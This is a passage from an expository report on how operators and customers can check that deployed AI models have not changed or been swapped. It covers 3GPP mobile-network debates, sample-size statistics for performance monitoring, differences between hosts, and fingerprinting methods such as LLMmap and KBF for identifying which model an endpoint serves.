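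The operator China Mobile, which 3GPP documents call CMCC, argued in October 2024 that neither conformance testing nor monitoring was enough alone. Its contribution appears in 3GPP's *Topic summary for [112-Bis][127] NR_AIML_air* (2024), a moderator's summary of company submissions. China Mobile argued that retesting every update would be a huge burden, and that even then no lab could reproduce every configuration and place in which a phone will work. Monitoring looks for deterioration in the model already in service, but China Mobile wanted post-deployment handling to make sure that a new model met the minimum before anyone loaded it.

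China Mobile therefore asked for a way to ensure that a phone always holds a validated model or never uses an unvalidated one.

The first half of this argument met little opposition. NTT DOCOMO, a Japanese operator, agreed that labs could hardly test every update, and Apple objected to the cost. The second half depends on how much harm a bad model does before monitoring detects it. If a phone picks the wrong beam, its connection may be slow for a few seconds. An operator may reasonably accept that risk if the base station detects the problem quickly and the old method still works. DOCOMO proposed this combination of monitoring and fallback, with requirements for how accurate the monitoring must be and how fast the fallback must happen. It also proposed running a suspended model alongside ordinary measurements and returning it to service once its predictions were good enough again.

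Intel's contribution took a middle position, in which phone makers could test updates against the requirements themselves before release, and the network would be notified whether each update had passed. China Mobile has since moved closer to DOCOMO's position. By February 2026, it was one of five organisations asking RAN4 to prioritise monitoring after activation.

### The proposal for a mandatory update report

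An operator that relies on monitoring still needs to know when to check a model. In April 2025 the Korea Testing Laboratory, a certification body, pointed out that the agreements then in force did not explicitly require a phone to signal that its model had changed. It proposed a message called "AI-ML-Model-Update-Report", which would be mandatory wherever validation after deployment relied only on the network's side, according to 3GPP's *Topic summary for [114bis][127] NR_AIML_air_part2* (2025).

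By August the laboratory had developed a smaller version, an "effective-from" signal, which 3GPP's *Topic summary for [116][132]NR_AIML_air_part2* (2025) lists among the company contributions. The phone would state which functionality had changed and from when. This signal would have to arrive no later than the first report produced under the new behaviour. A prediction made before the change but delivered after it would still count as old, because the cutoff would depend on when the decision was made. A short validation period with finer measurements would follow, during which the network could suspend its usual automatic reactions.

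The date also matters statistically, because without it an operator must test repeatedly for a change that could come at any time, and false alarms accumulate. The 20-request test described earlier would raise about 360 false alarms a year if it ran every hour, but only about one every two years if it ran after each of 12 dated updates a year. An operator that knew the date could also compare much larger samples, because it could separate observations made before the change from those made after.

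None of this helps with an update that the phone fails to report. Under the laboratory's rules, if the signal is missing, no validation period opens and routine monitoring continues. The proposal makes updates much easier to check when they are well organised and honestly reported, but other updates remain about as hard to check as before. The component trigger that Abraham and Bucknall propose for hosted models has the same weakness.

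Companies also disagree about which updates need a full test. The Korea Testing Laboratory would separate fine-tuning, which adjusts some of a model's weights and keeps its structure, from a model update, which replaces the model with one trained from scratch. Fine-tuned models would need only limited testing. Apple proposed a similar split in August 2025. Major changes, such as a new architecture or a large shift in the training data, would need validation before activation, while minor changes would need only monitoring.

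Either rule would save a lot of testing, but both assume that a small change to a model has a small effect. RAN4's March 2025 status report lists that assumption ("Fine-tuning might have little performance impact") as unresolved. For language models, it is plainly unsafe. The three lines that most changed Grok's behaviour in July 2025 did not alter its weights, and the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT so agreeable was further training of an existing model. Under the laboratory's definitions, further training of that kind would probably count as fine-tuning and get the lighter test.

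### What 3GPP agreed in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, RAN4 approved a description of the two options and a list of questions to answer before choosing. The hardest question about monitoring was whether it could "unambiguously identify individual model performance" with reasonable overhead. A phone's results also depend on the radio channel, interference, scheduling and any other AI models in use, so a drop after an update may have another cause.

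The August 2025 draft revision of TR 38.843 keeps both options but gives priority to monitoring, and says that reliable and testable monitoring procedures "can be established for all cases". Twenty-one organisations endorsed it, including Apple, Qualcomm, Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson, and a separate contribution from Nokia describes the priority as already agreed. But Ericsson told the same meeting that it was "not obvious as yet" whether monitoring could usefully identify the behaviour of an individual model. The priority seems to reflect cost and practicality more than proof that monitoring works.

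In November 2025, RAN4 agreed on a table of three ways to guarantee performance, so that companies would mean the same things by their terms.

| Check | When | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Conformance test before deployment | Before the phone ships | Test lab |
| Functionality test before activation | After the phone ships, before the new AI function is active | Phone maker's lab or test lab, still to be studied |
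| Functionality test after activation | Once the new AI function is active | In the field, still to be studied |

For 6G, the agreement leaves both kinds of post-deployment test for further study. The phrase "based on performance monitoring" is in square brackets, which mark unsettled wording in 3GPP documents. An earlier draft of the table, in 3GPP's *WF on [117][107] 6G AI* (2025), had a comment that testing after activation had not yet been introduced in Release 19. The agreed version omits the comment, and neither version includes the update report.

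Participants' positions were still far apart in February 2026. China Mobile, Huawei, OPPO, Qualcomm and the Chinese research institute CAICT wanted to prioritize monitoring. Qualcomm and the equipment maker CATT saw no need for a test before activation, arguing that a wholly new function would go through conformance testing anyway and that monitoring would be enough for a retuned model. Samsung would let phone makers run such a test in their own labs, while ZTE wanted a testing lab to run it. RAN4 is scheduled to finish its framework for 6G by the second quarter of 2027.

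In Release 19, a phone that predicts how its radio channel will develop can monitor its own model by scoring the predictions against later measurements and sending the score to the network. A lab could test whether phones calculate the score correctly, but 3GPP's draft *WF on requirements for AI/ML air interface normative work* (February 2026) records an agreement that Release 19 will specify no accuracy metric for this score.

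### A score that rises with the wrong model

Huang and colleagues give an example from channel compression in which monitoring could miss a mismatch even if every measurement were perfect. The example uses a score called squared generalised cosine similarity (SGCS).

The base station sends its signal from many antennas at once, with a different strength and timing at each, so that the waves reinforce one another at the phone. The list of settings, one complex number per antenna, is called a precoder. Let w be the correct precoder and w̃ the one that the decoder reconstructs from the phone's message. Then

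SGCS = |w̃ᴴw|² / (‖w̃‖² ‖w‖²)

The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two lists (after taking the complex conjugate of the entries in w̃), adds the products and squares the magnitude of the sum. The denominator removes the effect of overall strength. The score is 1 if the two precoders point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

Suppose there are two antennas, the correct precoder is (1, 1), and the decoder returns (1, 0.5). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 1.5, which is 2.25 when squared. The squared lengths are 2 and 1.25, and their product is 2.5, so the score is 2.25 / 2.5 = 0.9. A phone with a single antenna would therefore receive 90% of the signal power it would get with the correct precoder. A reconstruction of (2, 2) would score 1, and (1, −1) would score 0.

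In the simulation, a phone moves from one standard radio environment, "urban micro", where base stations are below roof level, to another, "urban macro", where they are above the roofs. Huang and colleagues trained one compression model for each environment. In one run the phone kept the micro model after the move, and in the other a controller switched it to the macro model. Switching raised the SGCS by about 10%.

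Huang and colleagues note that the score may rise after the move even if the phone keeps the wrong model, because the macro channel is simpler and so easier to compress. An operator watching the score might therefore never have switched models.

A better-chosen threshold doesn't solve this. Suppose, for illustration, that the micro model scores 0.70 in the micro environment and 0.75 in the macro environment, where the macro model would score 0.825. The operator wants an alarm at 0.75, when the phone has the wrong model, but not at 0.70, when it has the right one. If the alarm sounds whenever the score falls below a fixed threshold, any threshold that triggers it at 0.75 also triggers it at 0.70.

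The opposite error is also possible. A noisier signal lowers the score even if the model still suits its surroundings, in which case replacing the model would not help.

Huang and colleagues suggest that operators also monitor the statistics of the model's inputs, which would reveal that the phone had moved. Apple has proposed "shadow" operation, in which standby models run on the same inputs as the active one without affecting the service. In the invented example, the shadow run would show an obvious mismatch of 0.825 against 0.75. This is awkward to arrange for channel compression because the phone has the original measurements but usually no decoder, while the base station has the decoder's output but not the original measurements.

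RAN4's trials of channel compression show how much a score depends on the training and test data. Companies trained encoders to work with a decoder another company had supplied. According to the August 2025 draft, SGCS varied by as much as 30 to 50% depending on whose data they used, even though they had all generated it under the same simulation assumptions. When everyone used one pooled dataset, the companies' average scores were within about 2% of the overall mean.

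The second result is that encoders trained separately by several companies scored almost the same on the same test data. This is reassuring for engineers who want different companies' products to work together, but it also shows that a score is a poor way to identify a model.

### How far the comparison with hosted models holds

An outside user of a hosted model has fewer ways to check it than a network operator has. The clearest difference is that the operator can get ground truth, because a phone can measure which beam is strongest moments after the model predicts it. Some language-model tasks, such as arithmetic, have answers that a program can check, but no instrument can measure whether a summary of a contract is correct. Users who monitor scores on checkable tasks can therefore learn about only part of what they use the model for.

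Mobile networks also start from a certified device. Conformance testing gives the operator a baseline, so later monitoring only has to detect departures from it. A hosted endpoint usually has no such baseline, so it may have served the wrong model from the first day.

3GPP can also make signalling compulsory, so that a phone that doesn't send the required message doesn't conform to the standard. No standards body can compel hosts in this way. The nearest equivalent, the European code of practice, doesn't oblige third-party hosts to tell their customers anything. Even a compulsory message would come from the party that made the change, so an outsider would need something like attestation to verify it, in which hardware signs evidence of the software and data it has loaded.

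Networks also have the advantage of a fallback. The 6G study requires that the system can operate without AI, so an operator that distrusts a model can switch it off and accept a less efficient service. A business that has built its product on a hosted model can at best move to another host or another model. If someone has already acted on a wrong answer, it may have done harm that no fallback can undo. China Mobile's original case for validation before use is therefore stronger for hosted models than for beams.

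Phone makers and model hosts also have different incentives. When a phone's model gets worse, the phone's owner suffers along with the network, so the phone maker has a reason to fix it. 3GPP's debate is mostly about honest mistakes. A host that substitutes a cheaper model saves money for as long as customers fail to notice, so a test for hosted models may have to detect the change even when the host is trying to hide it. RAN4 wants tests that a phone cannot pass if it performs poorly in the field, but its monitoring proposals generally rely on the phone's reports without checking them.

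The outside user has two advantages over a network operator, the first of which is control of the inputs. An operator can't control the radio channel, which is why the score in Huang and colleagues' example could rise for a reason unrelated to the model. A tester can send a host the same prompts every week, so any change in the answers beyond chance must come from the host's side. A company loses this advantage if it monitors only its customers' live requests. If customers begin to ask easier questions in the same month that the host installs a worse model, the average score may not change.

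Phone makers do not generally share their models, so an operator cannot run a second copy as a reference and compare the outputs. For an open-weight model such as Llama, a tester with enough hardware can do what Apple proposed for standby models, by running the published weights on the same prompts that go to the host. The tester does not need correct answers, only a way to decide whether the two sets of answers differ by more than chance would explain.

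## What performance monitoring can reveal

A tester who monitors performance needs a set of questions and a way to mark the answers. The usual operations metrics are no substitute, because an endpoint's uptime, latency and throughput can all look healthy after its behaviour has changed (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*).

A tester can't be sure from scores alone whether the host has changed the model. A change in the score is stronger evidence that the model has changed than a steady score is that it has stayed the same.

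### What a moved score shows

A chatbot's score on live customer questions can fall because the questions got harder, even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy questions right and 60% of hard ones. In May, 80% of the questions are easy, so it scores 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%. In June, only half are easy, and the same model scores 75%. Scoring easy and hard questions separately would show no change in either score, but real questions rarely come with a difficulty label. Testing the model on the same set of questions each time avoids this problem.

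Even with fixed questions, a drop in score may come from the tester's own software or from something at the host other than the weights, such as the Ollama defaults that lowered one model's score by almost 17 points. Cai and colleagues add that if a host does not disclose its temperature, an auditor cannot tell whether a low score comes from a high temperature or a substituted model.

Some failures have little to do with the quality of the answers. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied hosts of open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025. Hosts of the same model charged similar prices but varied more in speed, the length of input they accepted, and how they reported errors. A question about a long document may therefore fail at a host with a shorter input limit. If the tester marks that failure as a wrong answer, the host's score falls.

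### What a steady score hides

A score is an average, so gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. Let b be the share of questions that an endpoint used to get right and now gets wrong, and c the share that it used to get wrong and now gets right. The score changes by c − b. If both are 10%, the score stays the same even though a fifth of the results have flipped.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, found that between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, the score on a US medical licensing exam fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of the answers differed. Some of these differences are due to chance. When they ran an opinion survey twice on each version, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed between runs. Those rates come from a different task, but they are far below 27.9%.

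Quantized models can be even harder to tell from the originals by benchmark score. Cai and colleagues measured Llama 3 70B at 78.17% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and an 8-bit copy at 77.84%. Each score varied from run to run with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points. Two single runs of an unchanged model would typically differ by about 0.2 points, so an auditor with one run of each model could not treat a gap of 0.33 points as evidence of a swap. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the 8-bit copy scored higher than the original, 33.21% against 29.55%.

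### How many questions a comparison needs

Suppose an endpoint's true accuracy was 80% and is now 78%. If a tester asks n independent questions before the change and n different ones after it, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of

√{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

where p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test flags a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction. To reach 80% power, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, or 2.80 in all. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

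n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 80% and 78%, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.1716 = 0.3316 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so the tester needs about 6,500 questions per side, or 13,000 in total. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of questions needed, because the formula squares the difference.

| True accuracy before and after | Questions per side |
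|---|---|
| 80% and 70% | 290 |
| 80% and 76% | 1,680 |
| 80% and 78% | 6,500 |
| 80% and 79% | 25,600 |

Asking the same questions both times is usually much cheaper, because it removes the luck of drawing an easier or harder set. What matters then is d, the share of questions that the endpoint gets right on exactly one of the two occasions. With δ for the difference in accuracy, the formula becomes

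n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

If the two sets of results were unrelated, they would differ on 33.2% of questions (d), and the test would again need about 6,500 questions (n). But a slightly altered model usually succeeds and fails on the same questions as the original. If d is only 4%, about 780 questions are enough. In a typical test of that size, 31 results would flip, 23 for the worse and 8 for the better. If the model had not changed, flips in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

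In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compare models question by question in this way and combine the results of several benchmarks. They report that they can confidently attribute an accuracy loss of just 0.3% to real degradation. By the formula, detecting a loss of 0.3 points with d at 1% would take about 8,700 questions, compared with about 280,000 per side with independent samples.

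Random sampling reduces this advantage. If it flips many results by chance, d rises, and when d is 10%, detecting the two-point drop takes about 1,950 questions. A tester who repeats the comparison every week also needs a stricter threshold to keep false alarms down. Tests built to detect any change in behaviour, rather than to measure quality, can find small changes with far fewer tokens.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

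In the best-known comparison of this kind, Chen and colleagues ran the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks, with the temperature at 0.1. They measured how much behaviour could change between two versions of what most people called the same model. The study did not uncover a silent update, because OpenAI had dated both snapshots and offered them under separate names.

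The most quoted result came from asking GPT-4 whether numbers were prime. In the version of the paper that first drew attention, all 500 numbers were prime. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the apparent collapse in accuracy came mostly from testing only primes. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". On a test with only primes, that change in the usual answer looks like a huge loss of skill.

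Narayanan and Kapoor argued more broadly that capability and behaviour are different. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage, which developers do not repeat for an existing model. Fine-tuning then affects which capabilities the model displays in response to a given prompt. A prompt that stops working may therefore indicate only a change in behaviour. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no evidence in the paper that GPT-4 had lost an ability.

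Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Always answering "prime" would have scored 50%, well below the March GPT-4's result. The two groups probably disagree because they tested different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts, but roughly 95% of the composites in that range have such a factor. Chen and colleagues sampled from all composites, so most of theirs were easy to recognise. For example, the March version rejected 16,450 because it is even.

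The June version may have done worse in the study because it had stopped following the prompt's instruction to think step by step. In March, GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning in answers averaging 638 characters, but in June its answers averaged 4 characters, little more than a bare "yes" or "no". Without the request for steps, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so about three-quarters of the gap disappeared when neither version was asked to write out its reasoning. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, although it doesn't prove that the June version could still have done the reasoning.

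The code results show the same problem more clearly. Chen and colleagues submitted GPT-4's solutions to 50 easy programming problems to an automatic judge, which accepted 52% of the March answers and 10% of the June ones. The June model wrapped its code in quotation marks meant for display, which made the program invalid. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the paper had not checked whether the code itself was correct. In a later version of the paper, Chen and colleagues removed the extra text and found that the accepted share rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. With only 50 problems, this is weak evidence that the code improved (p is about 0.065 if the samples are independent), but it rules out a fall in correct solutions to 10%.

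A change in formatting can also raise a score. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In one example from the study, the March version found the right answer but wrote it in a form that the surrounding software could not read.

Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. But the June version was plainly worse for someone whose program ran GPT-4's code unedited. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argued that a change in behaviour can break a product even if the model still has the ability, because the developer has to find new prompts that bring it out.

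### Comparing hosts of the same model

With open-weight models, a tester can compare hosts on the same day instead of tracking one host over time. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a chart by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, of one model's scores at 11 hosts. Eight had a median score of 93.3%, but Google Vertex had 83.3% and Amazon 80.0%. Groq and Azure had improved to 93.3% since an earlier version of the chart. Correcting faulty settings would explain such improvements, but the scores don't show what the hosts changed.

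Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight Kimi models, built a test of tool calls, which are structured requests from a model to another program, such as a search engine. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 fixed requests to a host and compares the tool calls with those from Moonshot's own API. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, which documents an adapted version, describes it as a check on whether a host faithfully reproduces the official API's behaviour.

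One measure is whether the host calls a tool on the same requests as the official API. Precision is the share of the host's calls that the official API also made, and recall is the share of the official calls that the host matched. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Because the model's choices are partly random, even Moonshot's own API averaged only 84% when tested against its earlier answers, with a low of 82.71%. Moonshot therefore set the pass mark at 80%. The other measure is validity, the share of tool calls that follow the format declared in the request. These are some of the results for Kimi K2's September 2025 version:

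| Endpoint or software | F1 | Tool calls | Valid calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI Turbo | at least 80% | 1,398 | 100% |
| Fireworks | at least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| Chutes | at least 80% | 1,271 | 96.7% |
| vLLM | at least 80% | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| Together AI | at least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

vLLM is a free inference engine that many hosts use, not a host itself. Its row shows what happens when someone runs Moonshot's published weights on it, so the table should not be read as a ranking of honesty. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account from vLLM, describes an even worse first run, which produced only 218 valid tool calls compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's API.

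The engineer traced the failures to three faults. vLLM left out the marker for the start of the model's reply, so the model often continued the user's text instead. It also converted empty messages into a form the chat template handled incorrectly, and it discarded some usable tool calls because their labels had an unexpected format. After corrections to the template, valid calls rose to about 1,000 with the same weights.

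Many of the remaining invalid calls named tools that were not in the request. Moonshot's own API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which restricts the tokens that the model can choose. Together AI and three other hosts scored between 72% and 73% on validity, close to vLLM, so they may have lacked such a component. A score of 100% may reflect this kind of component more than the model, since a host could add one to a cheaper model and get perfect validity. The host would still have to call tools in the same cases as the official API.

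Moonshot has since released a broader test alongside its K2.6 model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports widespread differences between Moonshot's own API and other hosts, and says wrong decoding settings caused many of the odd scores users reported. The new test checks those settings first. It then covers image reading, tool calls, programming and long mathematical answers, which can expose quantization damage that doesn't show in short answers. A full run took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each. Moonshot promises a public leaderboard of hosts, but the announcement gives scores only for its own API, such as 98.4% on the AIME mathematics competition.

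A host may behave measurably differently yet score no worse on a benchmark. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared six third-party hosts of a DeepSeek model with DeepSeek's own endpoint. All six gave a detectably different distribution of short answers, but the size of the difference had little relation to their accuracy on GPQA Diamond.

Longer tasks may be more sensitive to model changes. On Terminal-Bench, where a model works through a series of computer commands, DigitalOcean's pass rate was 82.6% in the quarter of tasks that used the model least and 13.6% in the quarter that used it most. DigitalOcean also had the largest occasional deviations in Wu and colleagues' long-text test. But long tasks tend to be harder for any model, and DigitalOcean's shortfall against the comparison endpoint did not grow steadily with task length. Wu and colleagues also ran the text test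 and the benchmark at different times, and they treat the connection as exploratory, which seems right.

### How Anthropic missed three faults

In August 2025 Anthropic took weeks to find the faults that were making Claude worse, even though it had full access to its own system. One fault, a routing error, began on August 5, and users began complaining early that month. Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback, and did not investigate until late August. It deployed a fix for the routing error on September 4 and finished installing it on its own platform on September 16, six weeks after the error began. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

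Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the model, and tested the change on a small group of servers. The company later wrote that these evaluations had not captured the problems users were reporting, and that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

The sample-size formula implies that the routing error would have been hard to find from an average score. Suppose accuracy fell from 80% to 70% on requests sent to the wrong server. When the error affected 0.8% of requests, the average would have fallen by 0.08 points, and detecting that would take about 3.9 million independent questions per side. At the worst hour, when the error affected 16% of requests, the average would have fallen by 1.6 points. Detecting that would take about 10,000 questions per side, which would still be difficult for an outsider to run in an hour.

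Testing away from live traffic also made the compiler fault easy to miss. The fault, which could remove the most likely token from consideration, appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests. It also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A workaround from December 2024 hid the fault until the following August, when Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had solved the underlying problem.

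The faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's routine load-balancing change. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

User complaints were useful here, but they are unreliable on their own. In 2023, when many people believed that GPT-4 was getting worse, sceptics favoured the explanation that experienced users notice more of a model's limitations. Complaints can therefore rise without any change in the model, and a company that dismisses them for this reason may miss a real fault.

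Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its live systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters, such as Thai script in an English answer. This narrow check is much better than a benchmark at detecting that fault, because such characters almost never appear unless something is broken. Wrong answers are common even when everything works, so a few more barely change a benchmark's average.

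### Monitoring a particular task

Performance monitoring works best when the tester wants to know whether the endpoint still does a particular job well enough. A company that ran GPT-4's code automatically in 2023 could have noticed the fall from 52% to 10% by testing fewer than 20 problems on each version. It could then have stripped out the quotation marks or returned to the March snapshot without knowing whether OpenAI had altered the weights, the prompt or the decoding software.

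For this purpose, the test should use the same prompts and software as the real work, because many of the failures occur there. A benchmark that accepts answers with extra quotation marks would have missed the fault that mattered most to this company. A business that uses a model for long programming tasks should test it on such tasks, since good results on short exam questions may be little evidence of how well it does them. The tester should also decide in advance how large a drop would matter, since there is no reason to pay for 13,000 questions to detect a two-point drop that the product can tolerate.

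If a host serves Llama 3.1 70B to a customer who paid for the 405B version, a performance test won't reveal the substitution when both models pass. A customer who only needs the task done can accept this. One who wants the model they paid for has to examine features of the answers that differ between the two models, whether or not the answers are correct.

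## Recognising which known model is answering

Re-identification matches an endpoint's answers, right or wrong, to those of a model the tester already knows. If one model reliably gives the same wrong boiling point for an obscure solvent and other models don't, that mistake identifies it better than even many correct answers to arithmetic questions.

### Three questions about identity

Checking whether an endpoint serves the right model can mean three different things. In identification, the tester picks the closest match from a list of known models. In verification, the tester checks whether the endpoint is serving the model the host named, and needs a reference only for that model. In change detection, the tester compares the endpoint's answers with its earlier ones to see whether it has changed, and doesn't need to know which model it serves.

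An endpoint can pass verification but still fail change detection. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded GLM-5's answers to 405 factual questions on the endpoint of its developer, Z.AI. When they first repeated the questions, 4.2% of the answers differed from the record. On September 10, about six months later, 16.5% differed, far more than chance would explain. A reseller that forwarded every request to Z.AI would have sold the genuine GLM-5 throughout, but its customers would have been getting different answers by September.

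Conversely, a host that has served a substitute since its first day fails verification but passes every test for change.

### How a fingerprint works

Asking a model for its name is an unreliable way to identify it, because many models have learned from other models' output and give the wrong name. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that only one of the 42 models tested correctly gave its exact version. SOLAR, for example, called itself GPT-3. Newer models still make this mistake. In tests reported in *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations. A host can also put any name in the system prompt.

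A fingerprint relies on patterns in a model's answers that the model can't easily describe. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes fingerprints from watermarks, which someone adds to a model or its output on purpose. The tester chooses prompts, sends them to known models and stores the answers, then sends the same prompts to the endpoint and compares its answers with the stored ones. To compare them, the tester may count matching answers, calculate a statistical distance, or use a classifier, a program trained to guess which model wrote a text.

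Much depends on the prompts. Pasquini and colleagues define two properties of a good one, using a measure d of how far apart two answers are:

- discrepancy between models: the average of d(v(q), v′(q)) over pairs of models v and v′
- variation within a model: the average of d(s(v(q)), s′(v(q))) over pairs of settings s and s′, such as different system prompts and temperatures

A good prompt q makes the discrepancy between models large and the variation within each model small. Many natural candidates fail on at least one of these. In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) asked models for a random string of four digits. Three models always answered 1234, so the prompt could not tell them apart. Llama 2 13B always answered 4529, which distinguished it from those three, but with a system prompt about Shakespeare it always answered 2341.

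### LLMmap and TRAP

LLMmap, a tool from 2024, identifies a model from its answers to eight prompts. Pasquini and colleagues picked these from about 50 candidates, and they include "Who created you?", requests that a model should refuse, and sentences in mixed languages. They trained a small neural network on answers that models gave under many system prompts and temperatures, then tested it with prompts and settings it had not seen. It identified the right model 95.3% of the time. Its accuracy was lowest, at about 85%, for Llama 3 70B, which it tended to confuse with a fine-tuned version of the same model.

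TRAP, from the same year, is designed to verify whether someone else's app is using a developer's model. It adds a string of gibberish to a request for random digits and uses the model's weights to adjust the string until that model gives a number chosen in advance. With four-digit numbers, the three models tested gave the chosen number in 95 to 100% of trials, and other models gave it at most 0.2% of the time. The method requires access to the model's weights, some system prompts break it, and a host could easily filter out such odd-looking requests.

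LLMmap is still widely used, though it does less well on some newer tasks. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used it to trace modified models to their originals, which it was not designed to do. LLMmap's top match was right in 5 of 22 cases.

### Questions at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang and colleagues' method, knowledge-boundary fingerprinting (KBF), verifies a model's identity by asking it factual questions. Common facts can't distinguish models, because most give the same correct answer, such as that water boils at 100°C. If a fact is too obscure, a model gives a different answer each time. KBF uses facts between these extremes, on which a model gives a steady answer, right or wrong, that other models often don't share. In a test of four models, each repeated its own answers to such questions 84 to 93% of the time, while the other three gave those answers 44 to 79% of the time.

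The method has three stages. First, the auditor asks the reference model to propose numerical facts in 15 fields, such as boiling points, chromosome counts and release years of programming languages. Software turns each fact into a fill-in-the-blank question. One question is about the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, for which GPT-5.4's stored answer is 126°C. The auditor usually drops a question if a small, cheap model gives the same answer as the reference. The auditor then puts each remaining question to the reference three times, once at temperature 0 and twice at 0.7, and keeps it only if all three answers agree. A boiling point may be off by 3°C, but a chromosome count has to match exactly.

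In the second stage, the auditor puts the surviving questions to the reference again and counts how many answers differ from the record. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 224 questions and a disagreement rate of 1.3%, or 3 answers. Because 3 could be a lucky result, the method uses a cautious upper limit, p₀, for the true rate. This is the rate at which a count of 3 or fewer would occur only 1% of the time:

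P(X ≤ 3) = 0.01, where X is binomial with n = 224 and probability p₀

Solving this gives p₀ of about 4.4%.

Finally, the auditor sends the questions to the endpoint under test and counts k, the number of mismatches with the record. The test flags the endpoint if k or more mismatches would occur less than 5% of the time at the rate p₀. For Sonnet, the threshold is 16 mismatches out of 224. An honest endpoint would typically have about 3, well below the threshold.

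Fang and colleagues tried this on 16 commercial endpoints from eight model families, letting each model stand in for every other. The test flagged all 155 swaps they counted as economically relevant, meaning that the substitute was in the same price tier as the named model or a cheaper one. It rejected none of the 16 controls, in which they tested an endpoint against its own record. With so few controls, this result only shows with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below about 17%. Another 28 controls in September 2026, with new questions and many newer models, also passed, which lowers that limit to about 7% for all 44 controls combined.

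The other 85 swaps were upgrades to a more expensive tier, and the test missed 13 of them. In ten of the 13, the named model was GPT-4.1 nano, one of the weakest in the set. A stronger model can answer most of the factual questions that a weaker one can, so it reproduces many of the recorded answers. The flagship models' answers differed from the recorded ones on only 17 to 21% of nano's questions, while nano's differed on 72 to 79% of the flagships' questions. The method is therefore best at detecting missing knowledge, which suits a customer worried about a cheap substitute, but a researcher who needs exactly the named model would also want to catch upgrades.

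Auditing GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model tested, with fill-in-the-blank factual questions cost about $0.67. A host that recognises a test can send it to the genuine model, but these questions are harder to recognise than most test prompts. Tian trained a classifier that recognised 98% of test prompts of several common kinds and mistook 1% of real user requests for tests. It recognised none of the fill-in-the-blank questions at first, and 40% after seeing one example.

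Fang and colleagues also audited 42 endpoints on eleven platforms that resell access to well-known models. They flagged 12, ten of which were advertised as Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. They treat a flag as a reason to investigate, since the test can't show what the reseller was running or why.

### An audit of resold access

Researchers at CISPA, a German centre for information security, and the University of Waterloo had already examined this market in *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). They call such services shadow APIs. The services sell access to models such as GPT-5 under their own accounts, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it, and don't document where the requests go.

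Zhang and colleagues looked for services that researchers use, starting with 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences. Of the 92 projects that called a language model's API, 21 used at least one shadow API. They searched GitHub for the addresses of these shadow APIs, found more projects and services, and repeated the search until they found nothing new. This gave 17 services, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 papers. They tested three, labelled A, E and H, because these were popular, publicly accessible and offered all the models of interest. The results describe those three between September and December 2025, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend them to the other 14.

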